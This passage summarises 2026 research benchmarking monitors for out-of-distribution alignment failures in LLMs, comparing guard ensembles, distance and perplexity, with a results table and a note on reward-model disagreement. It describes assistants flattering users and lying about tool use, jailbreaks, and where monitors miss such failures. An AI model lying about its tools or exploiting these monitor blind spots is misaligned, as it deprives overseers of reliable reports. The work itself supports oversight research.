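*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles with distance measures. Existing guard models have already trained on most known kinds of harm, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. These included extreme flattery, lies about using software tools, and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar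 safe conversations, then measured how many of the unfamiliar failures it caught.

They also tested *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts a text. To check for false alarms, they translated harmless conversations into Swahili.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
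| Highest score from five guards | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both measures | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The five guards did no better than one because their scores were highly correlated. With a different language model, the ensemble caught only slightly more than the single guard (33.5% versus 32.0%). Distance and perplexity helped more, especially with jailbreaks, where adding both raised the share caught from 46.3% to 70.0%. But the monitor with both measures still caught less than 3% of the conversations in which the assistant lied about using tools or wrote insecure code.

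The Swahili result shows that a text's distance from the training data reflects how unfamiliar it is, whether or not it is harmful. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to measure distance, the false alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the share of failures caught did not drop. Developers can therefore correct such mistakes with a few examples once someone has checked the flagged texts. A reward model's developer would likewise need people to judge whether an unfamiliar answer was brilliant, ordinary or nonsense, since all three could be equally far from the training data.

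The experiment doesn't test extreme harm directly, because these seven failures differ from the training data in kind rather than severity. In the guard's internal representation, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and adding distance gave the largest relative improvements for failures far from this line. A much worse version of a familiar harm might stay close to the line and so be harder to detect.

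Distance could also miss extreme outputs made of ordinary parts, like most of the record rows in *TabularMath*. Perplexity has a related weakness. Feng and colleagues found that averaging it over a whole conversation dilutes the signal when only a few words are unusual, so a proof whose advance lies in one unexpected step could look normal.

Reward models don't always disagree more about outputs that are farther from their training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies using an ensemble of three reward models. The policies whose answers lay closer to the reward models' training data produced more disagreement. With only three policies, this exact order would occur by chance one time in six, so the evidence is weak. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that measuring distance can replace measuring disagreement, or the reverse, and both might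 miss an extreme output written in familiar language.
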